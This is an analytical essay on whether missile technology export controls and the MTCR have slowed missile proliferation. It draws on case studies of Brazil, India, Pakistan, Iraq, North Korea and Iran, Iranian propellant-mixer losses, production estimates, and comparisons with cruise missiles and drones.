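Mistry (2003) concludes in *Beyond the MTCR* that the regime can weaken a state's determination to build missiles for a while but cannot prevent it from building them eventually. The Indian and Pakistani programs fit that conclusion, as does South Korea's return to longer-range missiles. Karp lists seven states that quit, including Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, and credits the norm against missile proliferation. He says their programs were not "technically unsupportable", since several of these states still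 develop space launchers.

Mistry and Karp can both be right. Controls may be unable to stop a determined government, and the governments that stopped may have done so for political reasons. It is unclear whether technical trouble helped to change their minds. In Brazil it probably did, since the stalled VLS was one reason the country joined the regime. Brazil kept its launcher, but this is poor evidence of technical strength because the launcher badly needed foreign guidance technology. South Africa gave up its launcher altogether, and Taiwan and South Korea suspended theirs. Karp is probably right that engineers could eventually have solved the problems these programs faced, but delay and cost can end a rocket program even when the rocket is technically possible.

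Four conditions might explain why some states stopped and others went on.

| State | Military threat in the 1990s | Relationship with the United States | Need for imports | Alternative supplier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Low | Wanted technology and better relations | High for guidance | Black market, Russia | Ended missiles, kept launcher |
| South Africa | Falling | Wanted sanctions lifted | High | Israel, until 1991 | Ended launcher |
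| Taiwan | High | Relied on US protection | Unclear | None known | Ended launcher, built cruise missiles |
| South Korea | High | Ally | High | None known | Limited range, later extended it |
| India | High | No alliance | Moderate and falling | Russia | Kept missiles and launcher |
| Pakistan | High | Partner, often under strain | High | China, North Korea | Kept missiles |

Neither a serious military threat nor dependence on imports explains the difference by itself. Taiwan and South Korea had dangerous neighbours, just as India and Pakistan did, but they could rely on American protection and stood to lose it if they defied the United States. South Korea and Pakistan both needed foreign parts, but South Korea got them from the United States, which set a range limit in return, while Pakistan got them from China, which did not.

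Brazil and India both wanted French rocket engines for their launchers, and the United States persuaded France not to supply either country. Both had used civilian rocket technology for missiles. But India had more of its own technology by then and two nuclear-armed or nuclear-capable rivals next door, while Brazil was making peace with Argentina, its only serious rival. The embargo hurt both countries, but only Brazil could join the regime on its members' terms without feeling less safe.

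So the controls seem to have worked best on states that needed foreign parts, had nowhere else to get them, and either faced no serious threat or had an ally to protect them. Six cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. American allies, for example, bought their technology in the West and had U.S. protection. Pakistan had strong reasons to want missiles, and China had strategic reasons to supply them.

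### Famous cases and attractive bargains

People write about missile programs that end dramatically or cause diplomatic rows, and a sample of those can make the controls look more or less effective than they were. Spector's list of the regime's successes includes Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan, South Africa, South Korea and even the delay to India's rockets, though he acknowledges that outside events helped in virtually every case. An analyst who started with Pakistan, North Korea and Iran would conclude that the controls had failed. Both samples omit the undramatic cases. A government may never start a program because its engineers report that they can't buy the machines, or a company may turn down an order because it expects its own government to refuse a licence. Hardly anyone records such decisions, so the well-known cases probably leave out some successes. They also leave out projects that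 died for lack of money before any control affected them.

When a bargain offers a country technology that an embargo would otherwise deny it, it makes no sense to ask what share of the outcome came from the embargo and what share from the reward, or to count them as two separate successes. Brazil joined the regime partly to buy guidance technology that the regime's members had refused to sell it. The offer was valuable because the refusal had worked, and membership would have been worth much less if Brazil had been able to buy a good inertial platform on the black market. South Korea's 1979 bargain had the same structure, since its reward was American parts that Washington could have withheld.

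Other incentives had little to do with missile controls. Even without a missile export list, the IMF could have made difficulties for South Africa, and the United States could have invited Russia to join the space station. These cases are better evidence of what money and diplomacy can achieve than of what denying components can. The members could ask for less in return for entry once denial stopped working. By the time they admitted India in 2016, it could make most of what they had refused to sell it, and they no longer asked it to give up its missiles.

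The terms also depended on timing. South Africa abandoned its launcher in June 1993, when the United States still required that of new members. Three months later it dropped the requirement, and Brazil kept its launcher. Both countries joined in 1995.

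## Recovered and destroyed equipment in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq, North Korea and Iran never accepted a bargain like Brazil's, and they kept building missiles as the controls tightened. Much of what outsiders know about their suppliers comes from equipment that inspectors found, investigators traced or air forces destroyed. These programs are a hard test for component controls because their governments had strong reasons to replace any foreign part they could.

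### Iraq and North Korea

According to Karp, the regime's worst offenders when it began were West European countries willing to supply larger booster engines to Iraq. UN inspectors entered Iraq after its defeat in 1991, and two years later they found two Condor II motors in storage there. The motors prove that finished propulsion equipment had reached Iraq, but not that Iraq depended on it. Iraqi engineers may have wanted them as samples to copy, and the find does not show whether any copying succeeded.

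The inspectors also found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for several of its missiles. This led the members to extend the regime to such warheads in 1992 and 1993, according to Spector. Iraq lost its missile arsenal because the Security Council ordered its elimination after Iraq was defeated in war, a result that export controls were never meant to achieve.

For North Korea, outsiders have had to rely more on what the government chose to display. Analysts long believed that the country had largely developed its rockets itself, from Scud technology it acquired through Egypt around 1980. In October 2010 it displayed the Musudan, a missile apparently derived from the Soviet R-27 submarine missile. A later analysis cited by Karp concluded that North Korea also relied on Russian supplies and technology for the Scuds and Nodongs it exported. Karp wrote that if this was right,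 Russia's compliance with the regime looked "dubious or its law enforcement comical". Analysts may be able to tell where a missile's design came from by seeing it on parade, but not who made its gyroscopes or whether the factory still needs foreign help.

North Korea was also a supplier, and its sales fell dramatically after the early 1990s. Joshua Pollack, who studied public intelligence reports on the trade, attributed part of the decline to export controls and the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 arrangement for intercepting suspect cargoes, but he thought the shortage of buyers mattered more.

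The Security Council's restrictions on North Korea go much further than what the MTCR asks of its members. The Council embargoes all the missile goods listed in the MTCR Annex, whereas the regime lets each government decide on most of them case by case. Resolution 2375 also called for inspections of cargo going to or from North Korea, and other measures restrict dealings with its banks. By 2018 North Korea had nevertheless demonstrated a missile with a range of about 8,000 km, enough to reach the western United States. Spector attributes the growth of the North Korean and Iranian programs partly to secret cooperation between the two countries, which export licensing in other countries can do little to prevent.

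### What Iran went on buying

US diplomatic cables contain allegations that Chinese-made graphite exhaust vanes were still reaching Iran in 2010, shipped through North Korea. The V-2 had used such vanes almost seventy years earlier. Every missile that steers with exhaust vanes needs its own set, so a builder without a domestic source has to keep buying them. Karp thinks the transfers support the view that Iran's missiles still relied on imported technology, despite their distinctive designs. The allegations are weaker evidence than a recovered part would be. Iran may also have been able to make vanes but preferred the Chinese ones because they were better or cheaper.

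Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile-defence specialist, disagreed with Karp, arguing that Iran's domestic industry had advanced too far for export controls to stop its progress, and that imports sped up the program but did not determine its direction. UN experts also disagreed among themselves, noting in one report "conflicting views regarding the impact of sanctions".

Iran's missile industry has grown a great deal since then, as Rubin expected. Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique's *Overcoming current and future challenges linked to missile proliferation* (2025) describes large improvements in the accuracy and reliability of missiles that can reach targets 2,000 km away. Iran put its first military satellite into orbit in 2020 and has since launched heavier ones on both liquid-fuel and solid-fuel rockets. It has also become a supplier to armed groups abroad. In December 2017 the American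 ambassador to the UN, Nikki Haley, displayed the remains of an Iranian-made ballistic missile that Houthi forces in Yemen had fired at Saudi Arabia. Iran has taught armed groups to combine simple parts they can find locally with more complex ones it sends them.

But Iran also kept importing. *How Iran can still build missiles* (Croucher, 2026) lists American criminal cases and sanctions from the past two decades involving specialised materials, guidance instruments and machine tools. In several cases, Iran was trying to buy both a product and the means of making it.

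| Purpose | Product that Iran bought or sought | Means of making it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Accelerometers and gyroscopes (US sanctions, July 2024) | A computer-controlled machine for making fibre-optic gyroscopes (US action against the ship carrying it, June 2025) |
| Light structures | American carbon fibre (purchases from 2007 to 2013) | Goods for a carbon-fibre production line (US sanctions, January 2016 and May 2025) |
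| Solid propellant | Ingredients (US sanctions, April and November 2025) | Mixers |

So a part made in Iran may still depend on imported equipment or materials. A gyroscope factory needs a suitable machine tool, and a carbon fibre plant needs equipment and raw materials. One machine tool can produce gyroscopes for years, so buying it could permanently end the need to import them. Blocking the sale of that machine may therefore matter more than blocking a shipment of gyroscopes. The need for imported equipment and materials also helps explain how Rubin and Karp could both be right, with Iran producing more and more of its own missiles while foreign suppliers remained important.

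Graphite has a longer record than most of these goods. In May 2023 American prosecutors charged a Chinese national with supplying Iran from 2019 to 2022 with isostatic graphite, a fine-grained form used in the nose tips of missiles. If the charge is true, Iran was still seeking high-quality graphite abroad about a decade after the cables about the vanes. That suggests Iran had difficulty making its own, though it could equally mean that Chinese graphite was easy to get and Iran saw no point in making it.

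All of this evidence comes from detected purchases. Some defendants pleaded guilty, but a sanctions notice is only a government's accusation, and some of the goods never arrived. Buyers often hide the Iranian customer behind intermediaries, so a manufacturer may not know where its product went. When a part is missing from the record, Iran may be making it, using up old stock or buying it undetected. Iran may also import a part when it has a domestic substitute that is heavier, more expensive or less reliable.

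### The propellant mixer

Propellant mixers are a better test of the controls than most parts, because Israel destroyed many of Iran's and analysts could watch what happened next. Makers of solid-fuel missiles usually use planetary mixers, whose blades circle a central point like planets, to blend the propellant's ingredients evenly. Iran values solid-fuel missiles because crews can fire them quickly. Crews generally have to fuel a liquid-fuel missile just before launch, when an enemy may spot them.

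The United States was itself slow to control propellant batch mixers. According to Bowen, a Pentagon official said in January 1989 that he had spent two years trying without success to get the Commerce Department to control them under the regime. The regime had existed for only those two years. American officials could still block individual sales, as they did when Iraq tried to buy mixers in October 1988, but no specific rule covered sales they didn't know about.

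Mixers are on the Annex today, but Iran acquired them anyway. *The campaign over planetary mixers*, an assessment from around the turn of 2026 by the Alma Center, an Israeli research centre, reports that Israel destroyed at least 12 in its strike on Iran on 26 October 2024. It also describes mixers going to a weapons site in Syria and to Hezbollah in Lebanon. Israeli commandos destroyed the one in Syria in September 2024, and a drone reportedly destroyed one in Beirut in August 2019. Iran's Revolutionary Guard probably supplied the mixer in Syria, according to PBS. Iran would be unlikely to have given mixers away if it were desperately short of them. The controls may have made mixers slower or more expensive to acquire, but by 2024 Iran had enough for a large industry.

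After the October strike, several analysts expected a serious shortage. Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in RUSI's *How Israel’s attack on Iran hurts Russia* that if Iran thought the losses difficult to replace, they could affect any decision to export short-range solid-fuel missiles to Russia. Almost a year later, in September 2025, the Associated Press's *Fearing Another War with Israel, Iran Begins Rebuilding Missile Sites* (Gambrell, 2025) reported no sign that Iran had acquired new mixers, but satellite images showed construction at Parchin and Shahroud, two of Iran's main solid-fuel plants. Ynet's *Iran starts rebuilding missile sites hit by Israel* quotes Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who thought the rest of the infrastructure was ready to start again if Iran could get mixers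 and a few other key items.

Israel attacked Iran's missile industry again in June 2025, and at the solid-fuel plants it mainly hit buildings that housed mixers. There would have been little left to hit if the October strike had destroyed all the mixers and Iran had not replaced them. Iran may have had more mixers than Israel destroyed in October, or it may have repaired some. Israel may also have bombed empty buildings to be safe. Satellite images usually show the roof of a mixing building but not the machine under it.

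### Was mixing the bottleneck?

Carl Parkin, then an undergraduate fellow at the same research centre as Lair, estimated how many missiles Iran could make. His analysis, published in September 2025, starts after the propellant is mixed. Workers pour it into a motor casing, which then sits in an underground pit for several days while the mixture hardens. Parkin assumed that this was the slowest step, so he calculated the number of motors a month by multiplying the number of pits by 31 and dividing by the days each motor spends in its pit.

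In *Always Be Casting*, Parkin explains that analysts can count the pits in satellite photographs taken before the buildings had roofs. He found between 44 and 56. With 44 pits and a hardening time of ten days, Iran could make 136 motors a month. He preferred a range of 136 to 217, close to an Israeli intelligence estimate of 240 missiles a month. The Israeli figure depended on a new facility, which Parkin identified as the latest expansion at Shahroud.

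An American intelligence official had given a much lower figure, 50 a month, in early June 2025. Parkin tried to reproduce it by leaving out the new pits and allowing 10 to 14 days for hardening, but still got 62 to 95 a month. He inferred that the American figure described actual output, and that Iran either was choosing to produce less than it could or was short of something else, such as propellant ingredients.

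His estimate depends heavily on the hardening time, which he took mostly from studies of small samples. He also assumed one motor per pit. Some factories elsewhere harden several motors in one pit, and if Iran put two in each, its capacity would be double his estimate. But his main point about the bombing doesn't depend on the exact total. Israel had not bombed most of the pits, including nearly all the newest ones at Shahroud, so Iran would need only mixers to use them again. If mixing had never limited production, recovery could be even faster.

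The American estimate came more than seven months after Israel destroyed at least 12 mixers. None of these sources measures output in the weeks after that strike, so how far it fell is unknown. But if 50 a month was roughly right, production was under way the following June despite the loss.

Production may even have increased after the June 2025 war. By Alma's account, Iran lost between a third and half of its roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles. According to Cregor (2026), in *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal*, Israel estimated that Iran had about 2,500 again before the next war began on 28 February 2026. To replace the losses in eight months, Iran would have needed to add between 100 and 160 missiles a month, which is at or above the prewar rate of about 100 implied by a later Western estimate. This inference is weaker if the second figure of 2,500 just repeated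 the old estimate. But if that figure is even roughly right, losing the mixers didn't limit Iran as much as Israel had hoped. Iran may have used motors it had already cast, built more liquid-fuel missiles or obtained mixers without being detected.

### Propellant ingredients

Mixers and propellant ingredients create different problems for export controls. A mixer lasts for years, so blocking new sales has little effect on a country that already owns enough of them. Each motor uses up its ingredients, so a producer has to keep obtaining more. But the ingredients are bulk chemicals, often with civilian uses, so a government that wants to stop them has to monitor a great deal of ordinary trade.

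In April 2025 an explosion killed at least 70 people at an Iranian port. Propellant chemicals may have caused it, though by September Iran had not explained the blast. A few days after the explosion, the US State Department sanctioned Chinese companies that it accused of supplying propellant ingredients. That November the Treasury Department sanctioned another network over hundreds of tonnes of ingredients supplied since 2023.

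The largest reported shipments came later in 2025. Alma cites reports of 10 to 12 voyages from China to the port of Bandar Abbas, carrying about 2,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate, a chemical used in making solid fuel. Governments control it less tightly than ammonium perchlorate, the better-known propellant ingredient. Control lists often leave gaps like this, which a catch-all control could cover if the exporting government wanted to stop the sale.

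The purchases suggest that Iran could still mix some propellant or expected to do so soon, because buying on this scale would make little sense if it expected to be without mixers for long. They also suggest that Iran could not make enough of these chemicals itself, or not quickly enough. Neither inference is certain, since a government expecting another war might stockpile chemicals that it could also produce at home.

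### After the 2026 war

The war that began in February 2026 did far more damage than the two earlier campaigns. In *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (2026), Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at King's College London, counts more than 40 ballistic missile industry sites that Israel and the United States targeted in strikes from 2024 to 2026. He says the two militaries concentrated on bottlenecks in guidance, propulsion, warheads, airframes, launchers and final assembly. They also hit universities and factories that made carbon fibre, steel and aluminium. The factories matter for self-sufficiency because Iran had spent years trying to produce such materials at home.

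Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in March that Iran could no longer produce ballistic missiles, and US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar claim in April, when attacks on the missile industry stopped. By September, American and Middle Eastern officials were telling the Wall Street Journal that Iran had resumed producing both liquid-fuel and solid-fuel missiles underground, using existing components. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran is producing new missiles in limited quantities from existing components* relays their account.

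In November a Western official told Bloomberg that Iran was making up to 50 missiles a month, about half the prewar rate. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* describes that figure as production capacity, which might be higher than actual output.

| Date | Source of the estimate | Missiles a month | What it probably covers |
|---|---|---|---|
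| Early June 2025 | US intelligence official | 50 | Actual output |
| Mid-2025 | Israeli intelligence | 240 | Output with the new facility |
| September 2025 | Parkin | 136 to 217 | Maximum solid-fuel capacity, given enough mixers |
| November 2026 | Western official | Up to 50 | Output or capacity, perhaps mostly assembly |

Iran may have recovered to half its prewar rate within seven months by assembling missiles from existing parts, which is much easier than making all the parts. Lamson thinks Iranian claims of continued production, if true at all, reflect this kind of assembly rather than rebuilt factories. A missile assembled in 2026 can use a motor cast in 2025, so it doesn't require a working propellant mixer. He estimates that Iran's prewar stock of finished components might be enough for hundreds or even thousands of missiles and drones. At 50 missiles a month, parts for 500 would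 last ten months, and parts for 2,000 would last more than three years. The November estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether Iran can mix propellant again.

New construction suggests that Iran intends to do more than use up old parts. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026) relays a BBC report that analysts saw digging and new buildings at Shahroud and at Garmdareh, near Tehran, in images taken that November. As in 2025, the buildings are easier to see in satellite images than the machines that will go into them.

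The estimates of Iran's remaining arsenal are even less certain. The Western official put it at no fewer than 1,700 ballistic missiles, and American officials gave a range of 1,500 to 2,500 but had low confidence in it. Bloomberg Economics estimated that Iran had fired at least 2,200 since February. Those two minimums add up to 3,900, which is 1,400 more than the Israeli estimate of the prewar arsenal, without counting the missiles that Israel and the United States destroyed on the ground. At its prewar rate, Iran would have built only about 850 missiles in that time, too few to make up the difference. Either some of the numbers are wrong or they cover different things. The Israeli estimate, for example, may leave out missiles that can hit American bases in the Gulf but cannot reach Israel. Lamson called the public estimates "all over the map", and a claim that production has recovered to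 exactly half deserves similar caution.

### Bans, embargoes and bombs

As in Argentina, an export ban could not remove equipment that the country already owned. Israel's bombing in October 2024 destroyed Iran's mixers, so Iran needed to import them again, and the ban on mixers, which had mattered little to Iran a month earlier, became much more important. The bombing caused the shortage, but without export controls Iran could have ordered new mixers openly, and the shortage might have lasted only until they arrived.

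Some of the enforcement went far beyond licensing. American special forces reportedly boarded a ship travelling from China to Iran in December 2025 and seized military cargo meant for the Revolutionary Guard. Other reports described mixers that left China and never reached Iran. Alma reasonably treats these interceptions as evidence that Iran depended on China to rebuild, but warns against assuming that Iran cannot make mixers itself. Iran has many capable engineers and a strong reason to try. If it succeeds, the first sign visible from abroad may be that it stops trying to buy mixers.

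UN embargoes are stricter than licensing but stop short of force. They apply the regime's list to countries that never joined it, including China, and prohibit exports that each government could otherwise choose to allow. In 2018, Spector described Iran as under a de facto embargo of this kind. American officials at the time mostly blamed continuing Chinese sales on weak enforcement, given the enormous volume of Chinese trade, and hesitated to call them deliberate policy.

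That explanation is harder to accept for some of the trade in 2026. Iranian customs data named Iran's Defence Ministry as the customer for about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use drone and missile components from China from January through June, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation relayed by The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. The goods included satellite-navigation devices and motors, many of which have ordinary civilian uses, and the data don't show how many went into missiles. But catch-all controls exist for sales like these, in which harmless-looking parts go to a customer of concern.

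## Country counts, cruise missiles and past forecasts

Iran and North Korea are unusual, because most governments have never built a long-range missile and several that started have since stopped. If controls on missile parts had a large effect, it should show up in the number of countries that have missiles and in the range of those missiles.

### How many countries have missiles

Karp's counts show the largest change. He writes that more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry, including space launchers, by the late 1970s. In the late 1980s about a dozen were actively considering an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which American analysts define as having a range above 5,500 km. By 2012 he saw only four candidates: Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan. He included Pakistan because he could not rule it out.

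The number of countries that own ballistic missiles of any range has hardly changed. Fetter (1991), in *Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, cites a Swedish institute's count of 25 countries that had such missiles or were trying to get them. American intelligence agencies counted more than 30 owners in the CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), a secret estimate that the agency released in 2024. Maitre and Héau (2020), in *Current Trends in Ballistic Missile Proliferation*, count around 30, and a map in the updated version uses data from 2023.

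| Period | What the figure covers | Countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Moving into long-range rocketry | More than 24 | Karp |
| Late 1980s | Considering an ICBM | About 12 | Karp |
| 1991 | Owning or seeking ballistic missiles | 25 | Fetter |
| 1995 | Having acquired ballistic missiles | More than 30 | CIA |
| 2012 | Candidates for an ICBM | 4 | Karp |
| Early 2020s | Owning ballistic missiles | About 30 | Maitre and Héau |

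Karp's drop from twelve countries to four is less impressive than it looks, because most of the twelve gave up only an ambition to build an ICBM, and few had a program close to success. The 1995 estimate named only three countries not hostile to the United States (India, Israel and Japan) that could develop one within about five years, and the analysts thought none of them would. Among hostile countries, they thought only North Korea might develop a missile with a range over 5,500 km within 15 years, one that could reach parts of Alaska but not the contiguous states.

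The total has stayed at about 30 owners despite considerable turnover. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia got rid of their larger missiles in the 1990s and early 2000s, according to Spector. Meanwhile, members of the regime were supplying missiles to other countries. The United States sold ATACMS, a missile with a range of up to 280 km, to Turkey, Greece, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Russia sold Armenia and Algeria a version of its Iskander with a range under 300 km. Bahrain and North Korea each count as one owner, although only North Korea can hit another continent.

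Scuds complicate the count further. Karp says that about a dozen countries already had them in 1987, and that the regime's founders had given up on stopping their spread and wrote the rules to avoid the problem. Tom Karako disagrees, arguing in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), that the regime's main purpose was to stop Scud-type missiles from reaching Soviet clients. Open Nuclear Network's *The Next 50 Years of Missile Proliferation* reports that Scuds or their derivatives have reached countries as far apart as Peru, Nigeria, Myanmar and Vietnam. Any that arrived after 1987 count as failures of the regime under Karako's account of its purpose, but not under Karp's.

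The clearest trend is that countries have shifted from importing missiles to making their own. Maitre and Héau find that international transfers were large at the end of the Cold War and just after the Soviet collapse, and that governments have largely curbed them since 2000. Over the same period, more countries learned to make missiles, including North Korea, Iran and reportedly Syria and Yemen. Maitre and Héau see this as proof that the controls stop transfers, and also as the reason the controls no longer matter much to those producers. Both points are fair, but the controls have had little success if a country builds a missile factory because it can't import missiles.

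In 2018, Spector sorted states into three groups. Ten had both weapons of mass destruction and missiles above the 300/500 threshold: the nine nuclear powers and Syria, which had chemical weapons. The second group, which had such missiles but no weapons of mass destruction, included Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan (with cruise missiles), Yemen, possibly Ukraine and a few owners of ageing Scuds. The great majority of states had neither.

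The list of countries has changed less since then than their missiles have. Syria's place in the first group has been in doubt since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. North Korea had suggested by 2024 that it had deployed three kinds of ICBM, according to 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* (2025). It is the only one of Karp's four candidates whose missiles have clearly exceeded a range of 5,500 km.

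### Two statistical studies

In *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime* (2017), Tyler Knox, an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania, compiled a data set of every ballistic missile that any country possessed as of May 2017 and traced how missiles had spread over time, worldwide and by region. He concluded that the regime had slowed the spread and limited new missile powers to fairly basic models. He also found serious gaps. Turkey is the regime's only member in the Middle East, imported missiles can help a country start making its own, and some members have undermined the regime's rules.

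Knox's design can show that missiles spread more slowly after 1987, but it is much weaker at showing why. The pace would also have slowed if most governments that wanted a Scud already had one, or if buyers had lost interest. The cut-off date also matters, because North Korea first flew an ICBM later in 2017, and one new missile power with a very advanced missile is a large exception to the finding about basic models.

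*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley, 2008), a peer-reviewed study of 119 countries from 1967 to 1997, estimated what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The chance rose with the number of bordering states that had them. It also rose when surface-to-air missiles were present, since these make bombers less reliable for attack and make a rival less able to hit back. Norms that arose from the regime lowered the chance, but they did not offset the effect of neighbours with ballistic missiles.

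This is the best statistical support for the regime, and it fits the histories of India and Pakistan, which armed against each other, and of Brazil and Argentina, which made peace. But the regime existed for only the last ten of the thirty years Barkley studied, and the Cold War ended in the middle of those ten. His result also concerns norms against having missiles, and does not show whether any country failed to build them because it could not buy a component such as a gyroscope.

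### What else changed after 1987

The end of the Cold War, rather than export controls, could explain much of the decline in missile programs. Karp thinks wars between states became rarer, which made large missile forces harder to justify. The Soviet Union, which had dominated the trade in complete missiles, broke up in 1991. Former members of its alliance wanted to join Western institutions and had good reason to scrap their Scuds even without export controls on components such as ball bearings.

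The timing is a problem for this explanation, though, because Maitre and Héau say transfers stayed high immediately after the Soviet collapse and fell only later. They attribute the fall partly to better enforcement of export controls, and also to the disruption of secret weapons programs and a wider political willingness to stop such sales. That fits the Condor II case, in which the first controls let a lot through and enforcement improved only under pressure.

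In the 1990s, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their soil. As Spector points out, a government that has given up nuclear weapons finds it easier to give up the missiles that would have carried them. An inaccurate missile with a conventional warhead has little military value. A single political decision can therefore lead a government to sign the nuclear treaty, cancel a missile and apply to join the regime. A researcher who looks only at the last two may wrongly conclude that one caused the other.

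All nine nuclear powers have missiles above the 300/500 threshold, and all can produce missiles at home. The regime's founders aimed to keep nuclear weapons and missiles apart, but export controls are not keeping any country with nuclear warheads from having a missile today.

### The critics' case

Sidhu made the best-known attack on the regime in *Looking Back*, an Arms Control Association article for its twentieth anniversary. He called the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst" on one specific objective, limiting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by limiting the missiles that carry them. He thought it had been reasonably successful at coordinating the export policies of Western governments.

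Sidhu notes that the dossier on weapons programs Iraq gave the UN Security Council in December 2002 named nine American companies, seven British ones and a French one as suppliers of missile technology. All three countries were founding members of the regime. He also argues that Israel, India and Pakistan tested new missiles in 1988 and 1989 partly in reaction to the controls, and that embargoes revived flagging domestic support for some programs. He says the regime thereby helped create a second tier of missile suppliers.

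The dossier is damaging, although Iraq bought much of its equipment in the 1980s, before effective national laws backed the regime. The missile tests are weaker evidence, because a missile that flew in 1988 was in development well before the regime was announced in April 1987. The announcement could at most have affected the timing or publicity of the test.

Other critics are closer to the governments that run the controls. Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a report for the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, which found that the regime had not achieved its core purpose. Officials from the seven founding governments have warned of "accelerating proliferation" of missile technology, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Proliferation Poses Global Risk*.

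The critics are mostly right if the regime is judged by its founders' aim, because the nuclear powers all have missiles. But "minimal" understates its effect on the spread of long-range missiles in general. Barkley found an effect on acquisition, and Knox found that newcomers mostly have simple missiles. Neither study can show how much controls on parts contributed.

### Cruise missiles as a comparison

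Comparing ballistic missiles with cruise missiles avoids some of these problems. A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead and runs its engine for most or all of the flight. The regime applies the same list and the same threshold to both kinds of missile. If lower tensions after the Cold War had reduced demand for missiles of every kind, cruise missiles should have become rarer too.

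Cruise missiles spread quickly. Alberque and Wright count three states with them in 1987 and 23 in 2021, plus the Houthis in Yemen. Their 1987 count is probably too low because it omits France. The 1995 American estimate lists a French nuclear cruise missile with a range of 400 km that entered service in 1986. Adding France would hardly change the trend.

The 1995 estimate anticipated this. It predicted that cruise missiles with ranges of 300 to 1,000 km would spread within 15 years, with "more leakage" than for ballistic missiles, partly because most of the technology had other uses and partly because cruise missiles were hard to capture under Category I. Many have a payload below 500 kg, which puts them in the more lenient Category II even when their range is long.

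A cruise missile can use more ordinary parts than a ballistic missile can because of how it flies. Its engine takes oxygen from the air, so it doesn't need the huge propellant load that makes rocket casings and motors so hard to build. The missile stays in the atmosphere, so it needs no heat shield for re-entry. Small aircraft already use engines, wings, control surfaces and autopilots that do much the same jobs as a cruise missile's.

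Satellite navigation made an even bigger difference. If an accelerometer misreads by a thousandth of g (0.0098 m/s²), the position error after t seconds is half that figure times t². After ten minutes the error is about 1.8 km, and the missile may still have an hour to fly. Before satellite navigation, a builder needed very good instruments or a way to compare the ground below with a stored map. With satellite fixes, the missile can correct the error throughout the flight, so a cheap accelerometer is good enough.

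The speed and altitude limits built into commercial receivers, which rule them out for a Scud, don't prevent their use in a cruise missile either. A cruise missile flying at 250 m/s a few hundred metres above the ground stays well under the cut-offs of 515 m/s and 18 km, and a propeller-driven drone is slower still, so the builder of either can use a receiver from a shop.

Cruise missiles also had more widely accepted uses. Karp notes that armed forces saw them as a less risky version of a strike aircraft, and that their use in the 1991 Gulf War made them a normal part of warfare. The Hague Code of Conduct, a 2002 agreement in which states promise restraint over ballistic missiles, does not cover cruise missiles. Sidhu adds that suppliers saw a profitable export market in conventionally armed cruise missiles. Most of the countries that the 1995 estimate lists as developing cruise missiles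 were already regime members or joined soon afterwards, including France, Germany, Sweden, Italy, Russia and South Africa.

*Climbing the Ladder* (Early, Fahrenkopf and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed study of every land-attack cruise missile that national militaries deployed from 1991 to 2015, found a related pattern. It first modelled which countries get such missiles, then what makes some countries' missiles more sophisticated than others'. Regime members had more advanced arsenals, other things being equal. Members may benefit from trading with one another, or countries with strong aerospace industries may be the ones that join. In either case, membership has not held back a country's own missiles.

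Ballistic and cruise missiles fared very differently under the same rules, which supports the view that controls work better when a weapon depends on specialised parts with few other buyers. But demand also changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the controls. Armies wanted accurate conventional weapons more than before, and cruise missiles met that need. Some of the 23 states would have bought them regardless of how hard the parts were to control, and some of the countries that gave up ballistic missiles may have come to prefer something else.

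### Parts in drones

Drones have weakened the controls further because so many of their parts are ordinary electronics. Karako mentions the many reports of Western-made chips and components in the Russian drones that attack Ukraine. Since 2022, Western export restrictions on Russia have been far stricter than the regime's own rules. Iran's Chinese navigation devices and motors are also parts that any maker of civilian drones buys.

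Chips found in crashed drones are good evidence that some chips get past the restrictions, but poor evidence of how much the restrictions hinder the builder, because examining a chip doesn't show what the builder paid for it, how many middlemen handled it or how long the factory waited for it. The chips do suggest that the builder preferred smuggled Western chips to the alternatives available. But if drones keep arriving in large numbers, any delay or extra cost has not been enough to stop production.

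### American drone exports since 2020

The regime's rules were limiting American drone exports while foreign drones spread. A large drone that crosses the 300/500 threshold falls into Category I, so members are supposed to refuse nearly all sales. In March 2018 the United States proposed moving drones with a top speed below 800 km/h into Category II. Every member must consent to a rule change, and some still refused after more than two years of meetings.

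The Trump administration then decided alone that, from July 2020, the United States would treat slower drones as if they were in Category II and decide on each sale individually. Cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones stayed under the old presumption of denial, and the ban on exporting factories remained. Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible, explained the decision in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020). He argued that it broke no rule, because a government can overcome a presumption when it has good reason.

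Ford argued more generally that rules built on fixed technical figures go out of date, however sensible they were at first. By 2018 the 1987 threshold also covered slow surveillance aircraft. If members refused to sell them, he said, buyers would turn to Chinese and other suppliers who imposed fewer conditions.

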